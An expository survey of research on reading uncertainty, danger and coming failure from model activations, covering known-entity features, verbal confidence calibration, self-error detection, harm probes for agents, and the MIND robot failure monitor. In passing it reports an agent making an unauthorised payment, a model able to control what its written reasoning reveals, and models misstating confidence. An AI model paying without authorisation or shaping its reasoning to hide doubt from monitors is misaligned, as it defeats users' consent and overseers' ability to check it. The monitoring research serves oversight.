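This explains one way a model can invent an answer. Suppose a chemist's name occurs often in the training data but the titles of her papers do not. When a user asks for one of her papers, her name activates the known-entity features, which suppress the refusal. The model can't recall a title, so it produces one that sounds right. If her name had been completely unfamiliar, the model would have refused. The risk is therefore greatest when a name is common in the training data but the requested facts are not.

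The evidence comes from attribution graphs, which trace how internal features contributed to a single output token, and from experiments that suppress or add features. The researchers gained satisfying insight from the graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The graphs also don't trace what determines the model's attention, and Ferrando and colleagues found that much of their features' effect was on attention.

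A model may also decline to answer for reasons other than ignorance. In an experiment reported in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a researcher told Claude 3.5 Haiku that it was a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27. It replied "I don't know!" and suggested playing with blocks. Without that instruction, it answered correctly. In the attribution graph, features for speaking as a child and a feature for problems that "cannot easily be solved" both increased the activity of features for an unknown answer. Anthropic presents this as a preliminary result from a single graph, but it suggests that an active "unknown answer" feature may reflect the role the model is playing rather than a gap in what it can recall.

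### Familiarity in newer models

Brzezinka looked for a similar signal in twelve newer models, using 1,200 real Polish people and places and 240 invented ones. Activations at the end of the question separated real names from invented ones in all four model families.

In Gemma-4-12B, the only model that declined to answer on its own, steering along a single familiarity direction at one layer controlled refusals almost completely. Lowering familiarity raised the refusal rate for well-known names from 24% to 100%, and raising familiarity cut the rate for unknown names from 73% to 0%. The second result fits Anthropic's account better than the small effect in Gemma 2 did, because raising familiarity was enough to remove the refusals.

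But familiarity doesn't explain all of this model's refusals. The well-known athletes it declined to discuss mostly had low familiarity scores (AUROC 0.955, based on seven refusals). For unknown and invented athletes, activations in later layers distinguished refusals from answers, but the familiarity score barely did. Brzezinka suggests that a separate direction in those layers controls refusal.

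Other models have the same signal in their activations but answer anyway. Qwen3-14B also separates real names from invented ones, but it answered every question about obscure Polish names, nearly always wrongly. Even for the most popular tenth of the names, only 16% of its answers were right. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) found a similar split across a range of models questioned about people. Some declined more often as names became more obscure, while others never declined and always produced a confident biography. For models that never decline, an external probe could provide the missing warning.

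A familiarity score is not the probability of a right answer. In Bielik-11B, a Polish model, the score rose steadily with the number of visits to a name's Wikipedia page. The share of right answers also rose, from 6% for the least visited tenth of names to 68% for the most visited tenth, so nearly a third of the answers about the most visited names were wrong. The score still helped predict errors after Brzezinka accounted for page visits and the kind of name, so it measures more than fame.

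The score also depends on a model's training. In Gemma-4 and Qwen3 models, it hardly varied with the popularity of real Polish names. Continued training on Polish text made it vary more in two other models, which suggests that the score partly reflects how much a model has read about a name.

### Single features or a probe

A named feature is easier to explain to an operator than a weighted sum of thousands of activations. Cho and colleagues measured how much accuracy this choice might cost in the smallest GPT-2 model. They used a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features, of which only 307 had a clear correlation with whether an answer was right. The strongest correlation was 0.238. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in correctness that the feature accounts for:

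0.238² ≈ 0.057, or under 6%

Linear probes accounted for more than 35%. The researchers conclude that the information is spread over many features.

That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison exaggerates how much worse the features perform. They came from layer 6 of 12, the deepest layer with a ready-made autoencoder, while the best probe used layer 11, the last layer, counting from zero. The signal is weaker in the middle of this model. In another of the paper's tests, AUROC was 0.70 halfway through the model and 0.77 at the end.

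The comparison is also between one feature and a sum of 768 activations, but an operator could read a sum of ten features too. Ten uncorrelated features that each accounted for 4% would together account for 40%. Real features overlap, so their total would be lower, but the result for single features doesn't rule out that a sum of a few features could perform nearly as well as the probe. The robot failure alarm in the first section is a sum of this kind.

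The result is also weak evidence about models other than GPT-2. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and has 124 million parameters, about a hundredth as many as Gemma-4-12B. It was not trained to decline to answer, which is the behaviour that the known and unknown features control in later models. In the same paper, the GPT-2 models also differed from the larger ones in where the signal was strongest and whether training on several datasets helped. If GPT-2's activations had bell-shaped distributions, a correlation of 0.238 would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.64, compared with 0.73 for the single feature in Gemma 2B. The questions were different, so this is only a hint that larger models may have more useful single features.

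Named features can also help a reader spot a misleading signal, an advantage that accuracy scores don't measure. In GPT-2, the features associated with wrong answers responded to hedging and abstract ideas, while those associated with right answers responded to names, numbers and specific facts. These features could reflect how people wrote the test answers rather than what the model can recall. Someone reading the list of features can suspect this immediately and test it on answers written in a different style. With only a probe, the problem might go unnoticed until the probe failed on a new dataset.

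A team that wants both can fit a probe and a short sum of named features at the same layer, on the same questions, and compare their performance, as the heart study did with its readable and opaque models. If the sum performs nearly as well, it can replace the probe. If it performs much worse, the probe can flag uncertainty while the features suggest possible reasons, but those reasons would be a post-hoc explanation.

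## Asking a language model how sure it is

Users of commercial models can rarely read a model's activations, but they can ask it how sure it is. The confidence it states is useful to them only if it is accurate, and explains the model's uncertainty only if it reports something the model had computed about its answer.

### Ways to ask

The most direct way is to ask for a number. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models to answer each multiple-choice question with a letter from A to D and a probability from 0 to 100, where 100 meant certainty and 25 was the right figure for a pure guess. A user can also offer a choice of phrases, such as "Almost certain", or, with access to token probabilities, ask whether a given answer is true and read the probability of the token "True". *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026)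 treats a stated score as one noisy observation, not as a calibrated probability.

The timing of the question also matters. Kale (2027), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for their confidence before and after they answered. The confidence they stated beforehand had an average AUROC of only 0.61 on factual and mathematical questions. Confidence stated afterwards was better in nearly all settings, especially in mathematics, where working through a problem can reveal how hard it is. But the operator then has to pay for a full answer before finding out whether to trust it.

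### How well calibrated the strongest models are

ConfidenceBench has 200 private questions of four types: spatial puzzles, exact calculations, the wording of well-known texts, and facts that only someone who was there could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk on a particular day. Of 15 models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier score, 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence every time.

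That baseline is easy for a capable model to beat. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 82.7% of the questions correctly, so it could have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% every time. On the scaled version of the Brier score described earlier, where zero means no better than a constant forecast, it gets

1 − 0.103/0.143 = 0.28

A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question had a Brier score of 0.105, almost the same as the model's, but answered only 70.5% of the questions correctly. The volunteer's scaled score was about 0.50. This is only one person, but it suggests that the model matched the volunteer's Brier score by answering more questions correctly, not by recognising its mistakes better.

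Harder questions give a much worse picture. For Humanity's Last Exam, the set of expert-level questions mentioned earlier, Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) describes a calibration error based on the confidence each model states with its answer. The calculation squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them, then takes the square root, so large gaps count for more. An encyclopedia article, *Humanity's Last Exam*, reproduces the figures from February 2026:

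| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 points |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 points |

On ConfidenceBench, Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly underconfident on all four types of question. Here it was almost certainly far too confident, since its accuracy was 34% and underconfidence would have required an average confidence below that.

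How the questions were chosen probably explains part of this difference. Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam could submit a question only if several frontier models had failed it. Even a perfectly calibrated model would look overconfident on questions selected because it got them wrong, and newer models may share some of the older ones' mistakes. Errors in the answer key also make models look more overconfident, because correct replies get marked wrong. The research organisation FutureHouse suggested in 2025 that about 30% of the exam's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong.

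A test on unsolved problems avoids both difficulties. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. It then spent up to three weeks on them. The researchers excluded 13 conjectures, mostly because these were already solved or badly stated.

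| Stated chance of success | Problems | Average stated | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (5%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (18%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (38%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The model's stated probabilities implied about 54 solutions, but it found nine. A calibrated forecaster's 60% forecasts come true 60% of the time even if it discards every forecast below 50%, so the model's choosing its own problems doesn't excuse the gap. Khaitan and colleagues found that the model often treated a promising first step as nearly a full proof.

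The order of the estimates was more useful, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more, and 5 of the other 70. But with only nine successes, the true AUROC could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9, and several of the solved problems were closely related. A mathematician could use such estimates to decide what to try first, but not to predict how many attempts will succeed.

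Developers may report measures other than calibration. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, gives results for factual questions that the model could decline to answer. A right answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1 and a refusal 0. Mythos 5.1 averaged 0.57, which could mean 57% right and none wrong, or 75% right and 18% wrong. Answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, so a refusal shows at most that the model's confidence was below that level. An operator who needs to distinguish 60% from 95% has to ask the model for a number and test it.

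The same document reports that Mythos 5.1 was more likely than recent Claude models to contradict its stated beliefs when its instructions called for it. Instructions to sound authoritative might therefore affect the confidence it states, so operators should test that confidence with the instructions they actually use. Checking the model's written reasoning for signs of doubt may not help much, because Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 to be among the most capable models it had tested at controlling what that reasoning contains.

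### Stored with the answer or made up when asked

A model's stated confidence could be calibrated even if it isn't based on an earlier estimate. When asked, the model might assess its answer for the first time, much as an outsider would. Or it might automatically compute an estimate while writing the answer, store it, and retrieve it when asked. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested these two accounts in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mainly on Gemma 3 27B with general-knowledge questions.

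The prompt contains a question, the model's answer, a line break, instructions for rating confidence, and a colon, after which the model gives its rating. In a language model, the activations at each token can depend only on that token and earlier ones, so at the line break the model has processed the whole answer but not the request for a rating. If the model produces a confidence estimate only when asked, there should be no estimate at the line break to change.

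The researchers found the direction in which activations differ between high- and low-confidence answers, and steered the model along it at a single token each time. Steering at the line break raised or lowered the stated confidence, depending on which way they steered, with the strongest effect at layers 21 to 25 of 62. Steering at the final colon had its strongest effect later, at layers 30 to 35, which fits the idea that the model stores an estimate first and retrieves it afterwards. Steering at the token just after the line break had no effect.

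To check whether the activations at the line break represent confidence in the answer or the answer itself, the researchers copied them from a low-confidence case into a high-confidence one. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer in the prompt had not changed. Copying from another high-confidence case had less effect.

They also cut the links that carry information from earlier tokens to the final colon. In a shortened prompt, cutting the link from the line break changed the rating in about 21% of cases. Cutting the links from the question and answer changed it in only about 10%, the same as cutting the link from an irrelevant token. So at the colon, the model seems to use information from the line break rather than reassess the answer.

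These results support the storage account, but the effects were partial. Even in the shortened prompt, about four in five ratings stayed the same when the researchers cut the link to the line break. In the original prompt, cutting it had no measurable effect, perhaps because the information can also travel through the more than 100 tokens of instructions. Kumaran and colleagues regard storage as the main mechanism but not the only one. They found similar patterns in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a model that reasons before it answers, but all three models tested are much smaller than frontier models.

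The stored estimate also differs from the probabilities the model gave to the words of its answer. Six measures based on those probabilities together accounted for 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while activations at the line break accounted for 38%. Stated confidence predicted right answers less accurately than the average token probability did (AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75), although Kumaran and colleagues call the stored estimate a richer evaluation of the answer.

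A model's stated confidence can match its internal estimate and still be a poor guide to whether its answer is right. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites a study by Miao and Ungar that found one direction in a model's activations for calibration and another for stated confidence. The two directions were perpendicular, so shifting the activations along one doesn't change their position along the other.

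### Judging its own answers

If a model stores an evaluation of its answer, it might use that evaluation to detect mistakes. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 general-knowledge questions, state its confidence, judge each answer right or wrong, and try again.

At first, 75.5% of the model's answers were right. When it checked them, it approved 98% of the right answers, but also 68% of the wrong ones. These figures imply that an answer it rejects has about an 84% chance of being wrong, so a rejection is a good reason to involve a person. An approval gives little reassurance, because an approved answer has about an 82% chance of being right, only slightly higher than before the check. After the second attempt, accuracy was 79.2%.

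The researchers then tried to predict the model's verdict on its wrong answers. Token probabilities were no better than chance (AUROC 0.481), stated confidence did better (0.737), and a probe of the activations at the line break after the answer did best (0.958). At that point the model had not yet received the request for a verdict, so the activations already contained much of its judgement.

A probe might succeed by using simple text patterns, such as the length of a question. To test this, the researchers trained a classifier on word statistics and the lengths of the question and answer. Its AUROC for predicting the verdict was only 0.564, so surface patterns cannot explain the probe's success. However, the probe was predicting the model's verdict on its own answer, not whether the answer was right. Even a perfect prediction of the verdict would miss the 68% of errors that the model labels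 correct.

There is weaker evidence that activations can predict which errors the model can fix. Among 856 wrong answers that the model changed, the probe predicted successful corrections with an AUROC of 0.614, while stated confidence and the other outputs did no better than chance. But the classifier based on surface text scored 0.585 for the correctness of second answers. If both figures refer to the same cases, the activations add little predictive information beyond the surface text. The result for Qwen 2.5 7B was stronger, at 0.774.

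### The knowing-saying gap

Stated confidence carried at least some information in both of these studies. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) describe a case in *The Knowing-Saying Gap* where it seems to carry none. They have a model solve arithmetic problems in two to four steps, each building on the last, and secretly replace one of the earlier answers with a wrong one.

Suppose a model has to calculate 3 × 3 and then double the result, and the conversation shows its first answer as 6. A model that corrects the error can still reach 18, while one that continues from 6 gets 12. This resembles an agent acting on a mistake it made several steps earlier.

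The researchers made 500 problems and 900 corrupted versions with five kinds of error: adding one, using the wrong operation, using the wrong unit, multiplying by ten, and taking the wrong percentage. They tested five variants of small models, two of which are the same model with and without written reasoning. For each, they trained a linear probe to distinguish corrupted conversations from clean ones. They then checked whether the probe's score also predicted which errors would change the model's final answer from right to wrong.

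| Model | AUROC for detecting the error | AUROC for predicting a spoiled answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.985 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.993 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.994 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.990 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 0.989 | 0.50 |

The probes detected the errors almost perfectly but predicted their consequences no better than chance. Measures based on the output probabilities were much worse at detecting the errors, with AUROCs of at most 0.694. None of the four variants without written reasoning produced an expression of doubt in any of its 258 conversations.

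The researchers report that when they asked the model for a confidence score from 0 to 10, its answers collapsed to two values, one at each end of the scale, and it was wrong about equally often at both. If a model is wrong 70% of the time whether it states 0 or 10, an operator learns nothing from its score. The paper does not include the underlying figures, so readers cannot judge how complete the collapse was. The result fits a finding cited in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time.

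"Knowing" may also be too strong a word for what the probes found. When Goel and colleagues averaged the activations over the whole prompt, a probe reached an AUROC of about 0.91 at layer 0, before the model had done any calculation. Much of the signal was available from the words and numbers themselves. But the probes also had AUROCs above 0.91 on kinds of error missing from their training, so they weren't just memorising each kind.

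Two features of the test help explain why the probe failed to predict spoiled answers. Every conversation contained an error, and the probe gave nearly all of them a high score, so the scores varied too little to be much help in ranking which answers the error would spoil. The test also had few usable cases, because the models without written reasoning solved only 23% to 31% of the clean problems, and an error can't spoil an answer that would have been wrong anyway.

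Written reasoning did not close the gap. Qwen3-4B solved only 12.8% of the clean problems when it reasoned in writing, compared with 29.1% when it did not, and its accuracy on the corrupted problems dropped from 27.9% to 1.2%. But its replies averaged only about 90 tokens, which is very short for a reasoning model, so a length limit may have cut them off.

The researchers also used the probe as an alarm that triggered one of three responses. These are the totals for 65 corrupted conversations with Qwen2.5-3B:

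| Response to the alarm | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to check its work | 0 | 0 |
| Have it redo the previous step | 21 | 16 |
| Write several continuations and keep the one with the lowest probe score | 4 | 1 |

Redoing the step corrected the most answers but made almost as many correct answers wrong. An operator who gets such an alarm would do better to check the earlier step independently than to let the model repair it. These results come from models with at most 8 billion parameters doing artificial arithmetic, so they show that a gap between activations and stated confidence can occur, but not how large it is in a frontier model.

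Kale's study gives some evidence from more ordinary questions that probes rank answers better than stated confidence does. In open models with up to 32 billion parameters, probes raised AUROC by 0.05 to 0.15. They also cut calibration error by up to 0.20, but that comparison favours the probes because they had been fitted to labelled answers to similar questions and the stated confidence had not.

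### Training models to report confidence

Training can give a model a reason to state its confidence accurately. The Brier score works as a penalty because the best way to lower it is to report the true probability. If a model has a 60% chance of being right, its expected penalty is

stating 90%: 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33
stating 60%: 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24

Other methods target particular causes of overconfidence. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* describes a method called ADVICE, which addresses confidence that depends too little on the answer the model has just given. Another method, ORCE, trains answers and confidence separately and tries to align their rankings. The paper also warns that good calibration doesn't prevent errors if the model's confidence never affects what it writes.

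Developers can also train a model's stated confidence to match something measurable about the model, such as how often it gives the same answer when asked the same question repeatedly. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* tried this on Gemma 3 4B. The version specified in advance failed, and only a version devised afterwards worked, so its success needs to be confirmed in a new test.

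Kale trains a separate predictor and leaves the model's statements alone. A probe first estimates, from activations after the answer, how likely the answer is to be right. The predictor then learns to produce the same estimate from activations before the answer, so if the probe gives 80%, the predictor's target for that question is also 80%. This training recovered much of the benefit of waiting for the answer, and the result carried over to other datasets in the same domain. The predictor's output can replace stated confidence on an operator's screen, but only if the operator has access to the activations.

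Training may improve a model's calibration without teaching it to recognise its errors. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict, before answering, whether they would get factual multiple-choice questions right. On questions similar to the training data, the models' confidence tracked their accuracy. In other domains, it tracked consistency, meaning how strongly a model favoured one answer over the others. Consistency tracking appeared earlier in training than accuracy tracking, and only consistency tracking carried over to new datasets.

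Confidence based on consistency is most misleading when a model keeps making the same error. If it would give the same wrong answer in 19 out of 20 attempts, its confidence would be about 95%. For subjects that the training didn't cover, an operator could get a similar signal from a model without that training by asking the question several times and comparing the answers, but this check would miss the same errors.

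## Reading danger and coming failure from a model's activations

A model's activations can also carry information about danger outside the model, such as a user's overdose or a robot arm about to miss its target. Researchers read this information with the same tools they use for uncertainty. The meaning of a reading depends on the examples they used to find it.

### The "afraid" direction

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for directions in the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to 171 emotions. For "afraid", the procedure was:

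1. Have the model write 1,200 short stories about a frightened character, 12 on each of 100 topics.
2. Average the activations over each story, starting at the 50th token, by which point the fear should be clear.
3. Average over all 1,200 stories and subtract the average for all the emotions.
4. Remove the directions along which activations vary most in emotionally neutral text.

The more closely the activations for a new text point in this direction, the higher the reading. To check that the direction responds to meaning and not just to frightening words, the researchers used the message "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain" and changed only the number. The reading just before the model's reply rose as the dose became dangerous. Nothing in the message expresses fear, so the rise must depend on what the model has learned about the drug.

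The reading tracks danger in this example, but it isn't a calibrated probability. The procedure used no data on what happens to people who take each dose, so a given reading doesn't correspond to a known frequency of poisoning. If the reading doubles, the risk may have risen by a tenth or a hundredfold. The direction also doesn't refer to any particular harm. A ghost story would probably raise the reading, while a calmly worded message about something dangerous might not. These directions reflect the emotion that matters at the current token, so the reading can fall a sentence later while the danger remains.

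To turn the reading into a risk estimate, someone would have to choose a harm, collect messages with known outcomes, and fit a correction like the two-number one described earlier for probes. Using the same data to train a probe for that harm directly would probably be better.

*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) gives two more reasons for caution, although it studied a different model. In ordinary text, about half of the emotion directions' peaks fell on tokens with no relevant content, such as "don't" or a citation mark, compared with two-thirds for random directions. The sixteen directions for kinds of fear also overlapped heavily. "Frightened" and "scared" shared 19 of their 20 strongest passages, so an operator should not read much into which fear word scores highest.

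### Harm in posts and in agents' actions

A probe trained on labelled examples has a clearer meaning, because it estimates how likely a text is to have the label. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026), in *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, trained linear probes to recognise social-media posts about self-harm. These are the AUROCs at the best layer of each model:

| Model | SH-Detection (clearer posts) | X-Sensitive (subtler posts) |
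|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.923 | 0.703 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.952 | 0.808 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.972 | 0.804 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.969 | 0.817 |

Given one post about self-harm and one other post, the Gemma probe scores the wrong one higher about 3% of the time on the clearer dataset and 18% on the subtler one. The researchers attribute the drop to the posts themselves. It doesn't come from moving a probe to new data, because they trained separate probes for each dataset. On X-Sensitive, the posts the probes missed were mostly ones that used figurative language, mentioned popular culture or discussed legal cases and news. The false alarms were mainly posts by mental-health campaigners, posts with content warnings and descriptions of someone else's crisis.

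Even a perfect score would show only that a probe's outputs match the labels people gave the posts. Someone deciding whether to intervene needs to know how likely a post's writer is to come to harm, which the score doesn't measure.

The study also shows that a direction like "afraid" can miss information. Subtracting the average activations for ordinary posts from those for self-harm posts gives a direction of this kind. For Gemma on X-Sensitive, the two groups' scores along this direction differed by only 0.71 standard deviations. If the scores were normally distributed, that gap would give an AUROC of about 0.69, compared with 0.817 for the probe. Much of the information seems to lie outside that single direction.

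An AI agent can cause harm without writing anything harmful. Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety from Within*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to check an invoice. The agent pays it without the user's authorisation, but the vendor and amount are correct and no single message looks wrong.

The researchers tested three guard models on pairs of records with identical messages and actions. In one record of each pair, the description of the tool that the agent used lacked some information, which made the action unsafe. The guard models' own scores identified the unsafe record no more often than chance, but a direction in the same models' activations identified it in up to 94% of pairs. When the researchers made the same change to a tool that the agent never used, as a control, the direction's accuracy fell to near chance, as expected.

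The direction for unsafe tool use was nearly perpendicular to the one for openly harmful content, and each was less accurate at detecting the other kind of harm. A probe trained only on harmful text could therefore miss the unauthorised payment.

Jiao and Anderson then trained one linear probe on both kinds of harm, using six collections of agent records. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged records that are unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe records that the monitor flags):

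F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 averages this with the same score for safe records. A coin flip scores about 50 when half the records are unsafe.

| Monitor | Trained on part of every collection | Tested collection left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on Qwen3-4B | 80.7 | 62.6 |
| Linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B | 81.6 | 58.3 |
| Several layers of Qwen3-4B combined | 86.2 | 65.7 |
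| Best guard model, not retrained | 62.3 | 61.1 |

The probes have a large lead on familiar kinds of records, but they lose most of it on a new collection, where the Llama probe does worse than the guard model. The Qwen probe's score falls from 77.5 to 41.7 on the collection that includes the altered tool descriptions. An operator should test such a probe on records from the agent it will monitor.

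The probe reads a second model's activations instead of the agent's, as in Srey and colleagues' workaround for private activations. The second model receives only the record, so the probe can't detect anything that leaves no trace in the record. The tests used finished records, so they don't show how early the probe could stop an agent.

Activations are less of an advantage when the harm is in the text itself. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) compared four probes with two specialised text monitors on replies from Qwen2.5-32B. The text monitors had AUROCs of 0.995 and 0.996, and the probes had AUROCs between 0.965 and 0.982. The probes need much less compute because the model has already produced the activations. For this reason, *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) combines probes with monitors that need more compute.

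Guan and colleagues also show why operators should check the false alarm rate after setting a threshold. They chose thresholds that gave false alarms on 5% of safe replies in one dataset. On new safe replies, the probe with the highest AUROC gave false alarms 19% of the time, compared with about 6% for each text monitor.

### MIND: finding and naming features in a robot's network

The robot policy in the first section is a type of network called a vision-language-action model. Ahmed and colleagues tested MIND, their method for monitoring them, on several such policies, including OpenVLA and π0.5, mostly in simulation.

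The first step is a sparse autoencoder. For OpenVLA, it rewrites the 4,096 activations at one layer using 16,384 features, about 50 of them active at a time. It processes each token separately, whether the token represents part of the image, a word of the instruction or part of the next movement. An earlier study by Swann and colleagues averaged all the tokens in a frame and found that at most one feature in ten was general. The others responded to only a few scenes or attempts. Ahmed and colleagues think the averaging partly caused this.

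The second step gives the features names from a fixed list of concepts, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next". The simulator records when each concept is true. For each feature and concept, the researchers calculate

precision = share of the feature's firings at which the concept is true
recall = share of the concept's occurrences at which the feature fires

Suppose a feature fires 100 times, and the gripper is about to close in 95 of those cases. If the gripper is about to close in 400 cases altogether, the precision is 0.95 and the recall is 95/400, or about 0.24. A feature is named after a concept only if the precision is at least 0.9, the recall is at least 0.05 and the feature fires at least 50 times. If several concepts qualify, the feature is named after the one with the highest recall.

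The name must then pass the same test on held-out attempts, which the researchers did not use to train the autoencoder or choose names. The firings must come from at least five attempts, with no more than half from any one attempt. For OpenVLA, the held-out attempts included a task that was new to every part of MIND. Names for both movements and states of the scene passed on these attempts. When the researchers applied the same rule to individual neurons, random directions and an untrained copy of the network, no names passed.

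The third step is to test whether the policy uses the features by steering with them. The researchers fixed a feature at 1.5 times its highest recorded value while OpenVLA controlled the simulated arm. For 12 of 14 movement concepts, the share of steps in the named direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%. Steering with other features or random directions raised it by no more than 8 percentage points.

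Steering π0.5 had the opposite effect. Raising a feature named for movement in one direction reduced such movement from 36% of steps to 6%, while raising random features gave 48%. Probes trained on labelled movements also pointed the wrong way, so the researchers attribute the reversal to how π0.5 encodes its movements, not to a naming error. The feature correctly predicts the arm's next movement, but using it to control the arm would send the arm the wrong way.

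### How the alarm explains itself

MIND's alarm uses five numbers for each named feature. The first is whether the feature is active now. The next three are the shares of the last 4, 16 and 64 frames in which it was active, and the fifth is how often it has recently switched on or off. Without this history, AUROC for OpenVLA fell from 0.89 to 0.81 on one group of tasks and from 0.92 to 0.79 on another.

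The alarm's score is a weighted sum of these numbers. The researchers fitted the weights by comparing frames from successful attempts with frames from failed attempts after the failure had begun. They left out the earlier frames of failed attempts, when the policy may still have been working normally. The alarm goes off if the score stays above a threshold for three frames in a row. The researchers set the threshold to give false alarms on about 5% of the successful attempts used for fitting, so the score can't be read as a calibrated probability.

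Because the score is a weighted sum, it can be divided exactly among the named features:

score − usual score = Σ weight × (current value − usual value)

The usual values are averages over successful attempts. In the first section's example, the gripper closes short of the bowl. With invented numbers and only one value per feature, the division might be:

| Named feature | Share of recent frames when active | Usual share | Weight | Contribution |
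|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl grasped | 0 | 0.50 | −3 | 1.5 |
| Gripper closing next | 0.75 | 0.25 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Gripper near the bowl | 0 | 0.30 | −1 | 0.3 |
| Arm approaching the bowl | 0.50 | 0.40 | −1 | −0.1 |

The contributions add up to 2.7, so if the usual score is −2, the current score is 0.7. The largest contribution comes from "bowl grasped", which is inactive but would normally have been active by now. The second largest comes from "gripper closing next". Since "gripper near the bowl" is also inactive, MIND reports that the policy decided to close the gripper too early.

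In a recorded failure of OpenVLA on the bowl task, the alarm went off at step 66, 32 steps after the failure began. The decision to close the gripper contributed 30% of the evidence and a forward movement 13%, and no feature for a grasped bowl had ever been active. A language model summarized this record in a short note, writing that the policy "decided to close the gripper five times" without a lasting grip. But the largest contribution, 32%, came from features that are active in every ordinary frame and were inactive here. From this, an operator can tell that something unusual was happening inside the network, but not what it was.

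### How much the names cost and leave out

Ahmed and colleagues compared MIND's alarm with one that reads all the activations directly.

| Policy and tasks | AUROC, named features | AUROC, all activations | False alarms, named features | False alarms, all activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, simulation | 0.991 | 0.988 | 3% | 6% |
| OpenVLA, Spatial tasks | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3% | 2% |
| OpenVLA, Object tasks | 0.89 | 0.91 | 5% | 7% |
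| OpenVLA, Goal tasks | 0.92 | 0.92 | 5% | 7% |
| π0.5, real robot, stove | 0.70 | 0.74 | 13% | 13% |
| π0.5, real robot, cups | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% | 13% |

The most impressive result is for π0.5 in simulation, where the named features also caught 99% of failures, compared with 95% for the full activations. They caught them a median of 10 steps after the failure began, instead of 25. However, the difference in AUROC is well within the margin of error, and the test included 88 successful attempts, so "half the false alarms" means about three instead of five.

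More importantly, the 0.991 for π0.5 in simulation comes from a tree-based model that the researchers used to score the named features, not from a weighted sum, so the exact division above doesn't apply to it. The OpenVLA results are better evidence about the weighted-sum version, whose scores can be divided exactly. That version did about as well as the alarm that uses all the activations.

The rewriting also loses information. On new arrangements of objects, the autoencoders for π0.5 failed to reproduce about a quarter of the variation in the activations. The alarm didn't seem to need the lost information, but fully explaining a failure might. Many concepts also have no feature. In a third policy, LingBot-VLA, features covered 37 to 39 of 74 concepts on one task and 16 to 23 on another.

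The missing names matter because MIND treats an inactive feature as a sign that the policy did not represent the concept. This is risky because a feature can be named for a concept with a recall of only 0.05, so it may be inactive in 95% of the cases where the concept is true. It helps that several features can share a concept, but the policy may also represent the concept in activations that no named feature covers. On the real robot, linear probes found every concept on the list, including many with no named feature. In the gripper example, the inactive "gripper near the bowl" feature is therefore weaker evidence than the active "gripper closing next" feature.

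MIND was also poor at identifying the type of failure, such as failing to grasp an object or failing to put it in the right place. Its notes gave the right type for 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures. A simple rule applied to the same record got 16 right, so the language model that writes the notes isn't the main problem. The concepts don't cover the stages of a task well enough to tell these failures apart.

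On the real robot, neither alarm was clearly better than chance. The operator stopped failing attempts after about two seconds, which left few frames that showed a failure. A version that averaged several scores did better on the stove task. It caught 8 of 11 failures, a median of two seconds before the operator stopped the arm, and raised one false alarm in eight successful attempts.

### Scores without reasons

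Most other monitors for these policies give a score with no explanation. *SAFE* (2025) trains a detector on the policy's activations in successful and failed attempts. The detector outputs one number for the likelihood of failure, and conformal prediction sets the alarm threshold. The researchers tested it on tasks outside its training data, which matters for a robot that receives new instructions. But in the gripper example, an operator would learn only that the attempt was likely to fail.

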